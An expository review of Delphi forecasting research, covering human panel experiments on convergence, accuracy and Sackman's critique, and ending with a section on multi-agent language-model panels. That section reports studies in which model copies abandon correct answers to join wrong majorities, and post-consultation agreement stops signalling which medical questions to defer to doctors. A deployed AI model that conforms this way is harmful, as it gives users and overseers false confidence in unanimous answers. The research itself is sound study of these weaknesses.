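### Comparisons with averages and meetings

A Delphi panel takes much longer than averaging one round of independent answers or holding a meeting, so it is worth running only if it does better than these simpler methods.

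Dalkey compared Delphi with discussion twice. In one comparison, two groups of graduate students each answered half the questions by questionnaire and discussed the other half, and each group discussed the questions that the other answered by questionnaire. The questionnaires were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussions on 7, which could be chance. In the other comparison, 23 students first completed two ordinary Delphi rounds, in which their median improved on 8 questions and worsened on 4. They then discussed the questions in twos and threes and answered again. The median improved on 9 questions and worsened on 8, so the discussion added almost nothing.

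Thirty years later, Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted the results of published trials:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plain average of independent answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| An ordinary discussion group | 5 | 1 | 2 |

They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of running a group.

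The first result is unlikely to be luck. If Delphi and a plain average were equally good and the trials were independent, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 decided trials less than 1% of the time. The second result is much less clear, since Delphi would win at least 5 of 6 about 11% of the time.

Even the first count is weak evidence, because it gives small and large gains equal weight. Dalkey's experiments would count as a success, although the second round improved the median only slightly. Researchers may also be less likely to publish trials in which Delphi failed, and ten unpublished failures would change the count from 12–2 to 12–12.

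Delphi can also win because it was compared with a poorly run alternative. In a 1966 trial by Campbell, groups of graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and the discussion groups on 2. But Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, points out that the discussion groups had no leader, worked under fixed time limits and had to vote openly at the end of each meeting. The indicators were also partly related to one another, so the 13 wins are weaker evidence than 13 independent wins would be.

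The comparison can also be unfair to Delphi. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes a trial in which Delphi did no better than discussion. The Delphi panellists received their written feedback while sitting in the same room, which removed some of the protection anonymity is supposed to provide.

Rowe and Wright say that typical laboratory versions differ from the original method in how expert the panellists are and what feedback they receive. They argue that a panel run to ideal specifications might do better than the trials suggest. That is possible, but the same differences make the count weak evidence about such a panel. In an introduction to their review, Armstrong (1999) adds that there are few validation studies and many of them don't describe the relevant conditions, so it's hard to tell which parts of the method affect accuracy.

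*Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, a later trial with ten estimation questions, fits the general pattern. Delphi was as accurate as face-to-face meetings on eight questions and more accurate on two, and it beat a plain average of independent answers. Prediction markets, in which people trade bets on the answer, never beat the meetings and did worse on three questions. Participants still preferred talking in person.

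### Sackman's critique and the replies

Sackman also worked for RAND, and drew on about 150 studies. He recommended that companies and governments stop using Delphi until someone had shown experimentally that it worked.

His main objection was that Delphi manufactures agreement. Once panellists see the median, he argued, they have in effect been given the "correct" answer, and anyone who still disagrees faces another tedious round. He compared this to a classic experiment in which people in a dark room watch a fixed point of light that seems to move. Their estimates of how far it moves soon converge when they hear one another's. OBrien cites three Delphi experiments that support this concern. In each, organisers gave panellists invented first-round results, and the average answer moved toward those results.

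Real panels have converged on wrong answers too. Sackman recounts that Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's developers, had seven panellists predict the winner of the 1952 American presidential election. After four rounds they converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower.

Agreement can also rise without anyone changing their mind, if the dissenters leave. In the five-person example, suppose panellist A drops out after round one and nobody else revises. The range of answers shrinks from 70 to 40, and the median moves from 80 to 85. This brings the median closer to the truth here, but would take it further away if the truth were 40. One study that Sackman cites found that people who dropped out had been more critical of the questionnaire than those who stayed. OBrien mentions one Delphi study that lost about 80% of its panellists.

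Sackman doubted that Delphi's experts were really experts. In one study, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave very similar forecasts about communication services in the home. OBrien reviewed a larger set of comparisons and, with one exception, also found little difference between experts and other people. But most of these studies didn't check the opinions they compared against events. Two groups can give the same forecast and both be wrong, so similar answers don't show that the experts knew no more. In an earlier study that did check predictions against events, the better-informed half of the participants scored 56% and the less-informed half 50%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

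He also argued that many Delphi questions are too vague to have a right answer. If a panel predicts when "mass information utilities" will become common, the answer could be the sixteenth century for someone thinking of printed books, the 1920s for someone thinking of radio, or some time after 2000. He believed that panellists gave such questions little thought. When he took part in a study himself, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about one every 19 seconds.

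The critique provoked an entire journal issue of responses. According to OBrien, Helmer called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, though he accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that it needed more research. Twiss thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but that RAND gave them some credibility by publishing them. OBrien concluded that the method's validity was "still unestablished" after 25 years of use.

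Sackman's case against treating consensus as evidence of accuracy is strong, and Dalkey's results support it. Sackman's case against the whole method is weaker. He had not systematically compared Delphi with its alternatives, and he acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. On questions with known answers, a second round has usually improved accuracy a little. Sackman knew of Dalkey's results but didn't think that performance on almanac questions was evidence about long-range forecasts.

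### From students to experts

Dalkey thought that almanac questions resembled the questions experts face, because both require people to estimate an answer from related knowledge. The students could estimate Kennedy's 1960 vote in Texas, for example, from what they knew of the state's population, politics and religion. He said that other experiments, on predicting economic and political events, had given similar results, but that these results needed confirmation under better controls.

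Moving toward the median brings estimates closer together in any panel, whether the panellists are students or surgeons. But how far they move toward the truth presumably depends on what the panellists know and whether they know different things. Experts who trained together and read the same journals may share a mistake, and then neither the holdouts nor the feedback would correct it.

*An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* tested Delphi on people doing their own jobs. Existing work groups forecast sales using four methods, including Delphi. All four were more accurate than an average of the members' individual forecasts, which were biased. The first round of Delphi and choosing the member whom the group thought most accurate gave some of the biggest improvements. The first-round result fits Dalkey's finding that most of the benefit comes early.

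Long-range forecasts have a less encouraging record. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a follow-up in which contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast reviewed their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become disillusioned with the project. Sackman objected to checking forecasts by asking for more opinions, but the contributors had little reason to exaggerate their own mistakes. This was a single study with no comparison group, so another method might have been just as optimistic.

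Many Delphi panels today, especially in medicine, can't make even this kind of check, yet Khodyakov and colleagues say that researchers use the resulting consensus as a form of evidence. If agreement rises from 60% to 90%, the increase may come from better judgment, conformity or dissenters dropping out.

Dalkey faced the same difficulty with value judgments, such as how a company should rank its goals. He proposed treating them as if they had correct answers when individual judgments weren't arbitrary, similar groups reached similar results, and panellists converged after feedback. The last condition is hard to reconcile with his own experiments, in which people converged far more than their accuracy justified. Similar groups can also reach similar results because they share a bias.

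Panels sometimes settle questions by consensus when there is evidence to check the answers against. Sackman describes an early 1970s Delphi study for the US government on how much asbestos fibre to allow in workplace air. According to the magazine report he quotes, all but one member of its expert health panel had been paid consultants to the asbestos industry or had received research funding from it. The exception, a Dr. Selikoff, asked why anyone was guessing about the effects of asbestos when studies of workers' deaths had already shown them.

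## What makes people revise toward the truth or toward the group

Dalkey's students moved strongly toward the median and weakly toward the truth, but his experiments couldn't show what determines the balance between the two. Later researchers controlled what people saw, who saw whose answers, and whether they could talk to each other.

Confidence may influence how people revise. In 2011, Fergus Bolger and three colleagues used forecasts of Australian rules football to study whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or only brings forecasters into agreement. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports that less confident forecasters were more likely to change their minds. This helps a panel only if the less confident forecasters are also less accurate.

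Bolger and Wright (2011) argue in *Improving the Delphi process*, a review of social psychology, that a panel improves only if people far from the truth change their answers more than people close to it, and mostly in the right direction. They warn that a confident panellist may seem important without knowing more, and that a majority can override a minority that is right. They recommend showing panellists one another's reasons in detail.

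### A majority against everyone

In a 2023 experiment, Bolger and colleagues showed people both reasons and an opposing majority. The 252 participants, recruited online, each made ten yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. They gave a reason for each forecast and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They then saw 6 to 18 other answers with reasons, and could revise their own.

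The other answers came from 30 people who had taken part earlier, so each participant faced a simulated panel. This saves a lot of recruiting. The researchers estimate that comparing panels of five and nine people would take 840 participants with real panels and about 120 with simulated ones, plus the few who supply the answers. Simulation also let the researchers choose which answers people saw, so that two-thirds always disagreed with the participant's own.

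Even so, participants changed at most just over one answer in ten. Those who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. Confidence made no difference this time, and neither did seeing three different arguments for each side instead of one. Panel size had a small effect, with the fewest changes in panels of ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, and nothing the researchers measured predicted who would become more accurate.

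This was a harsh test of revision because the majority's answer didn't indicate which answer was correct. A participant with the right answer saw a majority for the wrong one. In a real panel, the majority would usually have helped, since most participants started with the right answer on eight of the ten questions and opinion was evenly split on the other two.

The near-balance also suggests that the participants had some sense of when they were wrong, though too little to raise accuracy. As in the two-rate model of revision, if 70% of the answers start out right, the changes cancel out only if people are more than twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

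The yes-or-no format may also have made participants less likely to change their answers. Someone who is partly persuaded can move an estimate from 60 to 70, but can't move partway from "no" to "yes". Bolger and colleagues point out that real Delphi panels mostly use finer scales and change their answers much more.

### Numbers or reasons

Dalkey's small test found no benefit from sharing reasons, and later results are mixed. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) reports two of them. In *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005), feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments, which doesn't show that arguments work better. A 1974 experiment by Best supports sharing reasons more directly, because a Delphi group that received both statistics and reasons was more accurate than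 one that received only statistics.

In a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and others, spoken discussion made estimates more accurate than those of people working alone, while written feedback did not. But Becker (2018) points out in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the groups were very small and had several attempts at the task, while people working alone had only one. The extra attempts may have produced the gain.

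Bolger and colleagues note that, in research on advisers, people are more willing to take advice when it comes with reasons. This improves accuracy only if the better-argued answer tends to be right. They suspect that the link between good arguments and right answers is weaker for forecasts than for estimates, because an event may not happen even when there were good arguments for expecting it.

### Closer together, but no better on average

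Panels that exchange only numbers offer a simpler test, since nobody can win by arguing well. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. Each group answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006. The students answered every question five times and earned money for each estimate within 40% of the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, all twelve estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

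When students saw the others' estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the error of the group's answer did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. When they did not see the others' estimates, the spread and the group's error hardly changed.

A simple identity shows who gained from this:

average individual error = error of the group's mean + spread

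All three terms use squared distances, and the spread is the average squared distance from the group's mean. Suppose three people guess 60, 90 and 120, and the truth is 100. Their mean is 90, so its squared error is 100. The spread is 600, and the average individual error is 700. If all three people adopt 90, the spread falls to zero and the average individual error falls to 100, but the squared error of the mean is still 100.

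If the spread of estimates shrinks and the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Becker reports that Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. Seeing the others' estimates helped students individually, but the group's answer was no more accurate than it had been after round one.

The group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the difference between two kinds of average. They measured the group's answer with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so gives huge guesses less weight, but they showed students the ordinary mean. On all six questions, the geometric mean of the first estimates was too low and the ordinary mean too high, so the feedback pulled estimates up toward the truth. On the question about murders, for example, the true number was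 198, the geometric mean was 174, and the ordinary mean was 838 because a few people guessed enormous numbers.

That improvement came from one error offsetting another, and might not occur with other questions. The students' errors were also partly shared, since the geometric mean was too low by 12% to 55%, depending on the question. Like a judge's bias, a shared tendency to guess low doesn't average out as more people join the group.

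### Equal and unequal networks

Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the group's answer. With Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, he ran a larger one, published in 2017, in which 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. Of these, 1,040 were in networks of 40. Each person made an estimate and then revised it twice, each time after seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one central person had far more than the rest.

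In the equal networks, the spread of the estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's median fell by 12% and the error of its mean by 10%. As with Dalkey's students, agreement grew much more than accuracy, but here the group's answer clearly improved. The other 320 people revised without seeing anyone's estimates and did not improve, according to Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017).

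Becker explains the improvement with a standard model of how people combine opinions:

revised estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of the estimates seen

Here α is the weight people give their own estimate, from 0 to 1. If everyone in an equal network has the same α, their estimates converge but the mean doesn't change. The mean moves toward the truth if more accurate people have a higher α. Suppose two people guess 60 and 100, the truth is 100, and each sees the other's guess. If both use an α of 0.5, both move to 80 and the mean stays at 80. If the accurate person's α is 0.75 instead, that person moves only to 90 while the other still moves to 80, so the mean rises to 85.

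The participants behaved much like this. The larger a person's initial error, the more they revised (correlation 0.41). This is partly because people with wild guesses are usually far from their neighbours and have further to move. But among people equally far from their neighbours' average, the more accurate ones still moved less. Dalkey had found the same pattern among students equally far from the median.

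In the unequal networks, the group became more accurate when the central person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's estimate as the truth, and less accurate when it was on the other side. Yet the estimates converged in both kinds of network.

Giving a group's central person good information may not help the group reach the truth. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) gave people in laboratory networks private clues to an unknown fact and let them see their neighbours' guesses over repeated rounds. Networks with central influencers did poorly even when the clues were accurate, and did better when the central people received no clue. One reason may be that participants copied better-informed neighbours too little, so a central person with a clue may have passed on less of what others knew.

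### Discussion

Gürçay and colleagues asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building. In two conditions, students in groups of 8 to 10 then saw one another's estimates and confidence ratings, discussed each question in an online chat for 90 seconds, and answered again privately. Students earned money for their own accuracy in one of these conditions and for the accuracy of their group's median in the other. In a third condition, students answered twice on their own. Each condition had 92 to 96 students.

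Students working alone did not improve significantly on any question. Those who talked improved on 12 of the 16, however they were paid. The least accurate member of a group changed more than the others on every question, and the most accurate member changed less than the others on 12. Still, the groups' revised answers were less accurate than their most accurate member's first answer, so the groups hadn't fully used what that person knew.

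The study concludes that discussion improved the groups' collective estimates, but its main tests compare individuals' errors, which the identity shows can fall just because people converge. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) reanalysed the same data in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* and found that the group's mean had improved in 55% of cases, which is not clearly better than chance.

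This also helps explain why the study seems to contradict the one from Zurich. Gürçay and colleagues applied their own tests to the Zurich data, found a benefit there too, and concluded that the experiments agree. The experiments probably do agree about individuals, but neither provides good evidence that the group's average improved much.

Gürçay and colleagues also suggest a rule for how far people move. Under this rule, a student who expects to do better than six people in a group of ten would give their own estimate a weight of 60% and the group's median 40%. Revisions made this way would have been more accurate than the first estimates on 15 of the 16 questions. But that comparison doesn't test whether students followed the rule, and almost any move toward a sensible median would have helped most students.

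### Numbers and discussion compared directly

Becker and colleagues then ran an experiment with 4,000 people in groups of 20. Half the groups discussed a question in a chat room for three minutes. The other half spent the same time exchanging only numbers over several rounds. Each format had 100 groups, ten for each of ten questions.

Neither discussion nor exchanging numbers reliably helped. The group's mean became more accurate in 54% of the discussions and 45% of the numerical exchanges, both consistent with chance. In the researchers' reanalysis of earlier experiments, including those in Zurich and in the networks of 40, exchanging numbers had helped in 61% of cases, and they don't know why the new groups did worse. Still, the less a group's more accurate members revised, the more likely the group was to improve.

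Whether discussion moved a group toward the truth depended on the members' first estimates. Suppose four people guess 100, 200, 300 and 1,400, so their mean is 500, and one of them, picked at random, is more talkative than the rest. If the truth is 400, three of the four guesses are on the same side of the mean as the truth, so the talkative member would probably pull the group toward the truth. If the truth is 600, only one guess is on that side, so the talkative member would probably pull the group away from it.

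| Share of groups whose mean improved through discussion | Gürçay and colleagues' data | New experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most members start on the truth's side of the mean | 66% | 69% |
| Most members start on the other side | 36% | 40% |

Which side most members started on made little difference when groups exchanged only numbers. Discussion probably magnifies the effect of the starting majority because it lets some people influence the group more than others. Groups were much more likely to improve if their most talkative member had started on the truth's side, even though talkative people were hardly any more accurate than quiet ones. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* also links the effect of influence to people's starting estimates.

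This doesn't tell a panel which format to use, because the panel can't know whether the truth is above or below its mean. A panel that reports its median avoids part of the problem, since half of the first estimates lie on each side of the median.

### When revision helps

The best-supported condition for a group to revise toward the truth is that its accurate members keep their answers, but organisers can't check this until they know the correct answer. They can control how members are connected and what feedback they get, though there is less evidence about the effects of either.

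| Revision is more likely to help if | Support | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More accurate people revise less | Dalkey; Becker; Gürçay and colleagues; Becker and colleagues | Several experiments, though only the first two compare people equally far from the group |
| No one has far more connections than the rest | Becker | One experiment on estimates; Agranov and colleagues find a similar problem in a different task |
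| Most people in a discussion start on the truth's side of the mean | Becker and colleagues | Two sets of data, analysed by one team |
| People see reasons as well as numbers | Best | One experiment; Dalkey's small test found no benefit |
| Members are willing to change their estimates | Gürçay and colleagues | One study, with a weak correlation; open-minded people in Bolger and colleagues' experiment changed more but did not gain accuracy |
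| People's errors point in different directions | The arithmetic of averaging; the shared underestimates in Lorenz and colleagues' data | None of these experiments varied it |

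## Delphi-style rounds among language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) have a language model play every part in a Delphi study. Five copies of the model act as panellists with different personas, such as a malware analyst and a security compliance officer. Each receives the same briefing and gives an estimate with reasons. Another copy acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them. The panellists then revise their estimates, and the final answer is the average of the revised estimates.

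To check the estimates against known values, Lorenz and Fritz used published success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the other rates and descriptions of the agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as panellists, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was between 0.87 and 0.95. The panellists answered only once, so the test shows that a first-round average can be accurate, but not whether a second round improves it.

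When Lorenz and Fritz compared the language-model panels with human experts, the panels did complete two rounds, but the questions had no known answers. On one set of questions about cyberattacks, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while that panel's estimates differed from a second human panel's by 16.6. GPT-5.1's estimates therefore differed from the second panel's by at least 11.6 points on average.

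The second round mostly produced agreement. On questions about ransomware, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 in the second. The GPT-5.1 and Opus panels never saw each other's answers, and the gap between them hardly changed, from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first answers and by the disagreement between models.

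One of the ransomware questions shows how a panel can discard a good answer. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and the average payment was $550,000. The question didn't make clear whether to estimate the average among victims who paid or among all victims. The human experts estimated the average among those who paid, but four of the five Opus panellists averaged over all victims and started from about $165,000. The fifth started at $575,000, but after the mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest, it cut its estimate to $275,000 because it was "an outlier on the high side". The GPT-5.1 panel split the same way, but its outlier kept its answer and explained that the others were probably answering a different question. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, all ten panellists started within 6% of $550,000.

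### What a vote on the first answers already provides

As with Delphi medians, a panel's agreement can rise without changing its answer. If six of ten panellists answer yes and the other four then switch to yes, the majority answer is the same as before. Later rounds can beat a first-round majority vote only if they overturn wrong majorities more often than right ones.

Agreement among copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among independent panellists, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three panellists are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single panellist's.

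Random sampling gives copies of a model somewhat different answers, but they have the same training, so they can't fill in one another's gaps the way people with different experience can. Giving the copies different personas may not help much. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security-specialist personas with five identical "superforecasters", the panel's estimates moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus.

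### Medical questions: more agreement, less information

In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) recorded every vote before and after a round of consultation. Three copies of a model took the roles of different medical specialists and separately answered a multiple-choice question. Each then read a short summary of all three analyses and could change its answer. A final call to the model chose the panel's answer, which nearly always matched the majority of the revised votes.

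They tested three downloadable models on questions from the US medical licensing exam and on a set of Vietnamese medical questions:

| Model and questions | Right: vote on first answers | Right: after consultation | Unanimous: before / after | Unanimous answers that were right: before / after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B, US | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.2% / 96.8% | 89.9% / 84.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, US | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.3% / 96.1% | 94.0% / 92.0% |
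| Llama 3.1 8B, US | 66.5% | 67.1% | 55.8% / 83.7% | 79.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, Vietnamese | 70.5% | 71.1% | 72.3% / 94.9% | 79.8% / 72.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Vietnamese | 69.3% | 69.4% | 79.4% / 90.8% | 76.0% / 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Vietnamese | 47.9% | 49.1% | 40.6% / 65.1% | 64.3% / 53.7% |

Consultation changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points compared with a vote on the first answers. It made the panels unanimous much more often but made their unanimous answers less reliable.

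This matters if a system uses disagreement to decide which questions to pass to a doctor. Qwen3's error rate is 16.7% when it answers all the US questions. If it passes the 20% with the least agreement to a doctor, its error rate on the rest is 10.2% using the votes from before consultation and 15.5% using the votes from after. Agreement after consultation is therefore almost useless for deciding which questions to pass on.

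Another way to measure the loss is to pick one right and one wrong final answer at random and compare the agreement behind each. The right answer had more agreement 62–69% of the time before consultation and 54–57% afterwards, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%.

This happened because dissenters usually joined the majority, whether or not they were right. When the first votes split two to one, a dissenter with the right answer adopted the majority's wrong one 59–72% of the time. Dissenters with a wrong answer joined the majority only slightly more often, 63–78% of the time. Split panels that became unanimous then looked the same as panels that had agreed from the start, but they were much less accurate. On the US exam, Qwen3 panels that ended unanimous were right 90% of the time if they had started that way and 59% if they had started with a two-to-one split.

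Nguyen and colleagues also simulated a panel in which only the dissenters who were wrong switched. This panel was unanimous about as often as the real one, yet its agreement remained nearly as informative as before consultation. So convergence doesn't have to destroy this information. The real panel's agreement became less informative because its dissenters switched with little regard to who was right.

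The models answered without extended reasoning, and the summary report drew on only the opening of each analysis. But the same loss occurred when the panellists read one another's full analyses, so the summary did not cause it. A panel of stronger models might resist a wrong majority better.

### Talking compared with thinking again

In later rounds, panellists see one another's answers and also get another attempt, so an improvement may come from the extra attempt rather than the exchange. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these effects using teams of ten copies of a small model. Each copy answered and then revised its answer twice, after which the team voted. In the debate condition, the copies saw one another's answers and reasons. In a second condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third, it also saw reasoning about unrelated problems,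 to test the effect of a longer prompt.

The table shows how often the final vote was right on hard versions of grade-school maths problems and on questions from subjects such as college physics and accounting:

| Model and questions | Debate | Each copy alone | Unrelated reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, maths | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
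| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, other subjects | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, other subjects | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other subjects | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Copies working alone did better than debating copies in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens.

On maths, Qwen's debate reached 58.8%, far above what any vote on the ten first answers could have reached, because at least one of those answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems. But the copies reached 61.0% without any exchange, so the exchange doesn't explain the gain. Part of the gain may have come from the prompts, since the first limited the working to four lines and the revision prompts didn't.

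When copies of Ministral debated maths problems, their accuracy fell from 27.7% in the first-round vote to 20.7% after the debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna looked at the 100 cases that the copies solved alone but not in debate. In 56 of them, most copies had the right answer before the debate started.

Their headline figure for conformity, 85.5%, probably overstates how often copies gave up their own answers, because it seems to count every copy whose answer matched the previous majority, including those that had agreed all along. When copies saw only unrelated reasoning on the four-option questions, the measure was still about 25%, the rate expected by chance. The comparison between debating and working alone doesn't depend on this measure.

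### Who sees whom, and how much they listen

In human groups, the structure of the network affected whether estimates moved toward the truth. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the network structure among seven copies of a model that judged whether 448 claims from 2025 were true. Each copy gave its own vote weight α and each neighbour's vote weight 1 − α, with every vote scaled by the voter's stated confidence. It then adopted the answer with the greater total weight.

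With GPT-4o, accuracy was highest when α was 0.75:

| Weight on own answer (α) | Two neighbours | Six neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 74% |
| 0.75 | 79% | 85% |
| 1 | 78% | 80% |

Panels with more connections also agreed faster. At α = 0.75, they took an average of 5.1 rounds to agree with two neighbours per model and 3.4 with six. But more connections and less weight on each model's own answer led to more high-confidence errors by the panel.

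The same α gives a panellist's own answer less weight when it has more neighbours. If everyone is equally confident and α is 0.75, a panellist with two neighbours has 60% of the total weight, so its neighbours can never outvote it. With six neighbours it has a third, and five opponents are enough to change its answer. Even at α = 1 the panellists weren't independent, because they still read their neighbours' reports before answering.

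It is also unclear how much the rounds contributed. A single GPT-4o was right on 70% of the claims. A vote on the seven first answers might account for part of the rise to 85%, but Han and colleagues don't report one. The standard errors reached almost 9 points, so some of the differences between networks may be noise.

Han and colleagues also tested panels in which a central copy makes the decision after reading the others' reports. When the panel mixed two models, the central copy agreed more often with panellists running its own model (87% compared with 74% in one case). They interpret this as a bias toward similar reasoning. But copies of one model share knowledge and mistakes, so they would agree more often even if the central copy ignored the reports.

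The models in that experiment are old, and newer ones may herd less. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had populations of 13 models recommend songs from their lyrics, with or without seeing how many earlier panellists had recommended each song. When the songs were in random order, seeing the counts moved the models' recommendations away from their independent choices nine times as far, on average, as it moved people's choices in a well-known experiment with song downloads. More capable models diverged less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the most popular songs were at the top. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back toward the songs people liked independently, while the model populations showed no consistent correction. Choosing a song has no right answer, though, and the people heard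 the music while the models only read the lyrics.

### Yielding without losing the original premise

A panellist that joins the majority may still have the information that led to its first answer. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. Suppose a model must name the country where a writer was born, and knows the writer was born in Lyon. It answers "France" without mentioning Lyon. Three scripted panellists then all name another country, and the model answers again.

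Ni and Zou used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words it is ready to produce. They checked whether the intermediate fact, Lyon in this example, ranked among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated control. Among models that had yielded, the difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5 4B, 24 in Gemma 4 E4B, 22 in Qwen3.6 27B and only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B.

This evidence concerns a premise behind the first answer and doesn't show that the model still believes that answer. But the model may still be able to use the premise. When Ni and Zou pushed the smaller Qwen model's internal activity toward the premise, the original answer became the most likely again in 41% of tests, compared with 8% for a control. The same intervention had no effect on Llama and almost none on Gemma.

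The models may also have worked the premise out again from the question instead of retaining it. When Ni and Zou hid the model's first answer, the premise still appeared in all four models that yielded, including Llama. Hiding the answer also raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5 4B yielded from 8% to 89%, and lowered Llama's from 90% to 71%. So an experiment's conformity rate can depend heavily on what the prompt includes.

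Accuracy can also fall without conformity. In another test, three copies of Qwen3.6 27B debated factual questions freely. Their majority answer was right 78% of the time after the first exchange, 30% after the second and 44% after the third. Of the 648 individual answers that were right after the first exchange, 414 changed to something that no other copy had said, and only 2 changed to another copy's answer. Ni and Zou found that garbled or empty replies didn't account for the fall, and its cause remains unknown.

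### Where consultation helped

The clearest gain over a simple vote came when Nguyen and colleagues used consultation selectively. The model answered each question five times independently, and the system kept any answer given at least four times and sent the other questions to a panel. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Vietnamese questions, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 49.7% for a vote on the five answers (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.6 to 3.3 points). Selective consultation made no clear difference in the other five combinations of model and exam, so the one gain could be due to chance.

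Using different models helped one panellist a lot. Nguyen and colleagues combined Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B in a panel. Before consultation, this panel was unanimous on 39.6% of the Vietnamese questions, compared with 72.3% for three copies of Qwen3, but its unanimous answers were right more often (86.3% compared with 79.8%). Agreement was therefore more informative when the models differed, as we would expect if their errors overlap less.

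After consultation, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 63.1%, while the two larger models changed by less than a point. As in many of the human experiments, a weak member improved far more than the group did. On questions where the three had split two to one, the final answer was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a vote on the first answers. Across all questions, the panel scored 69.7%, while Qwen3 alone scored 71.9% with a vote on five independent answers.

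In all these experiments on questions with right answers, every panellist received the same question and evidence, whereas Dalkey's students may have known different things about telephones in Africa. Giving each model a different document would be a fairer test of what rounds can add, because a lone dissenter might then have seen something the majority hadn't.
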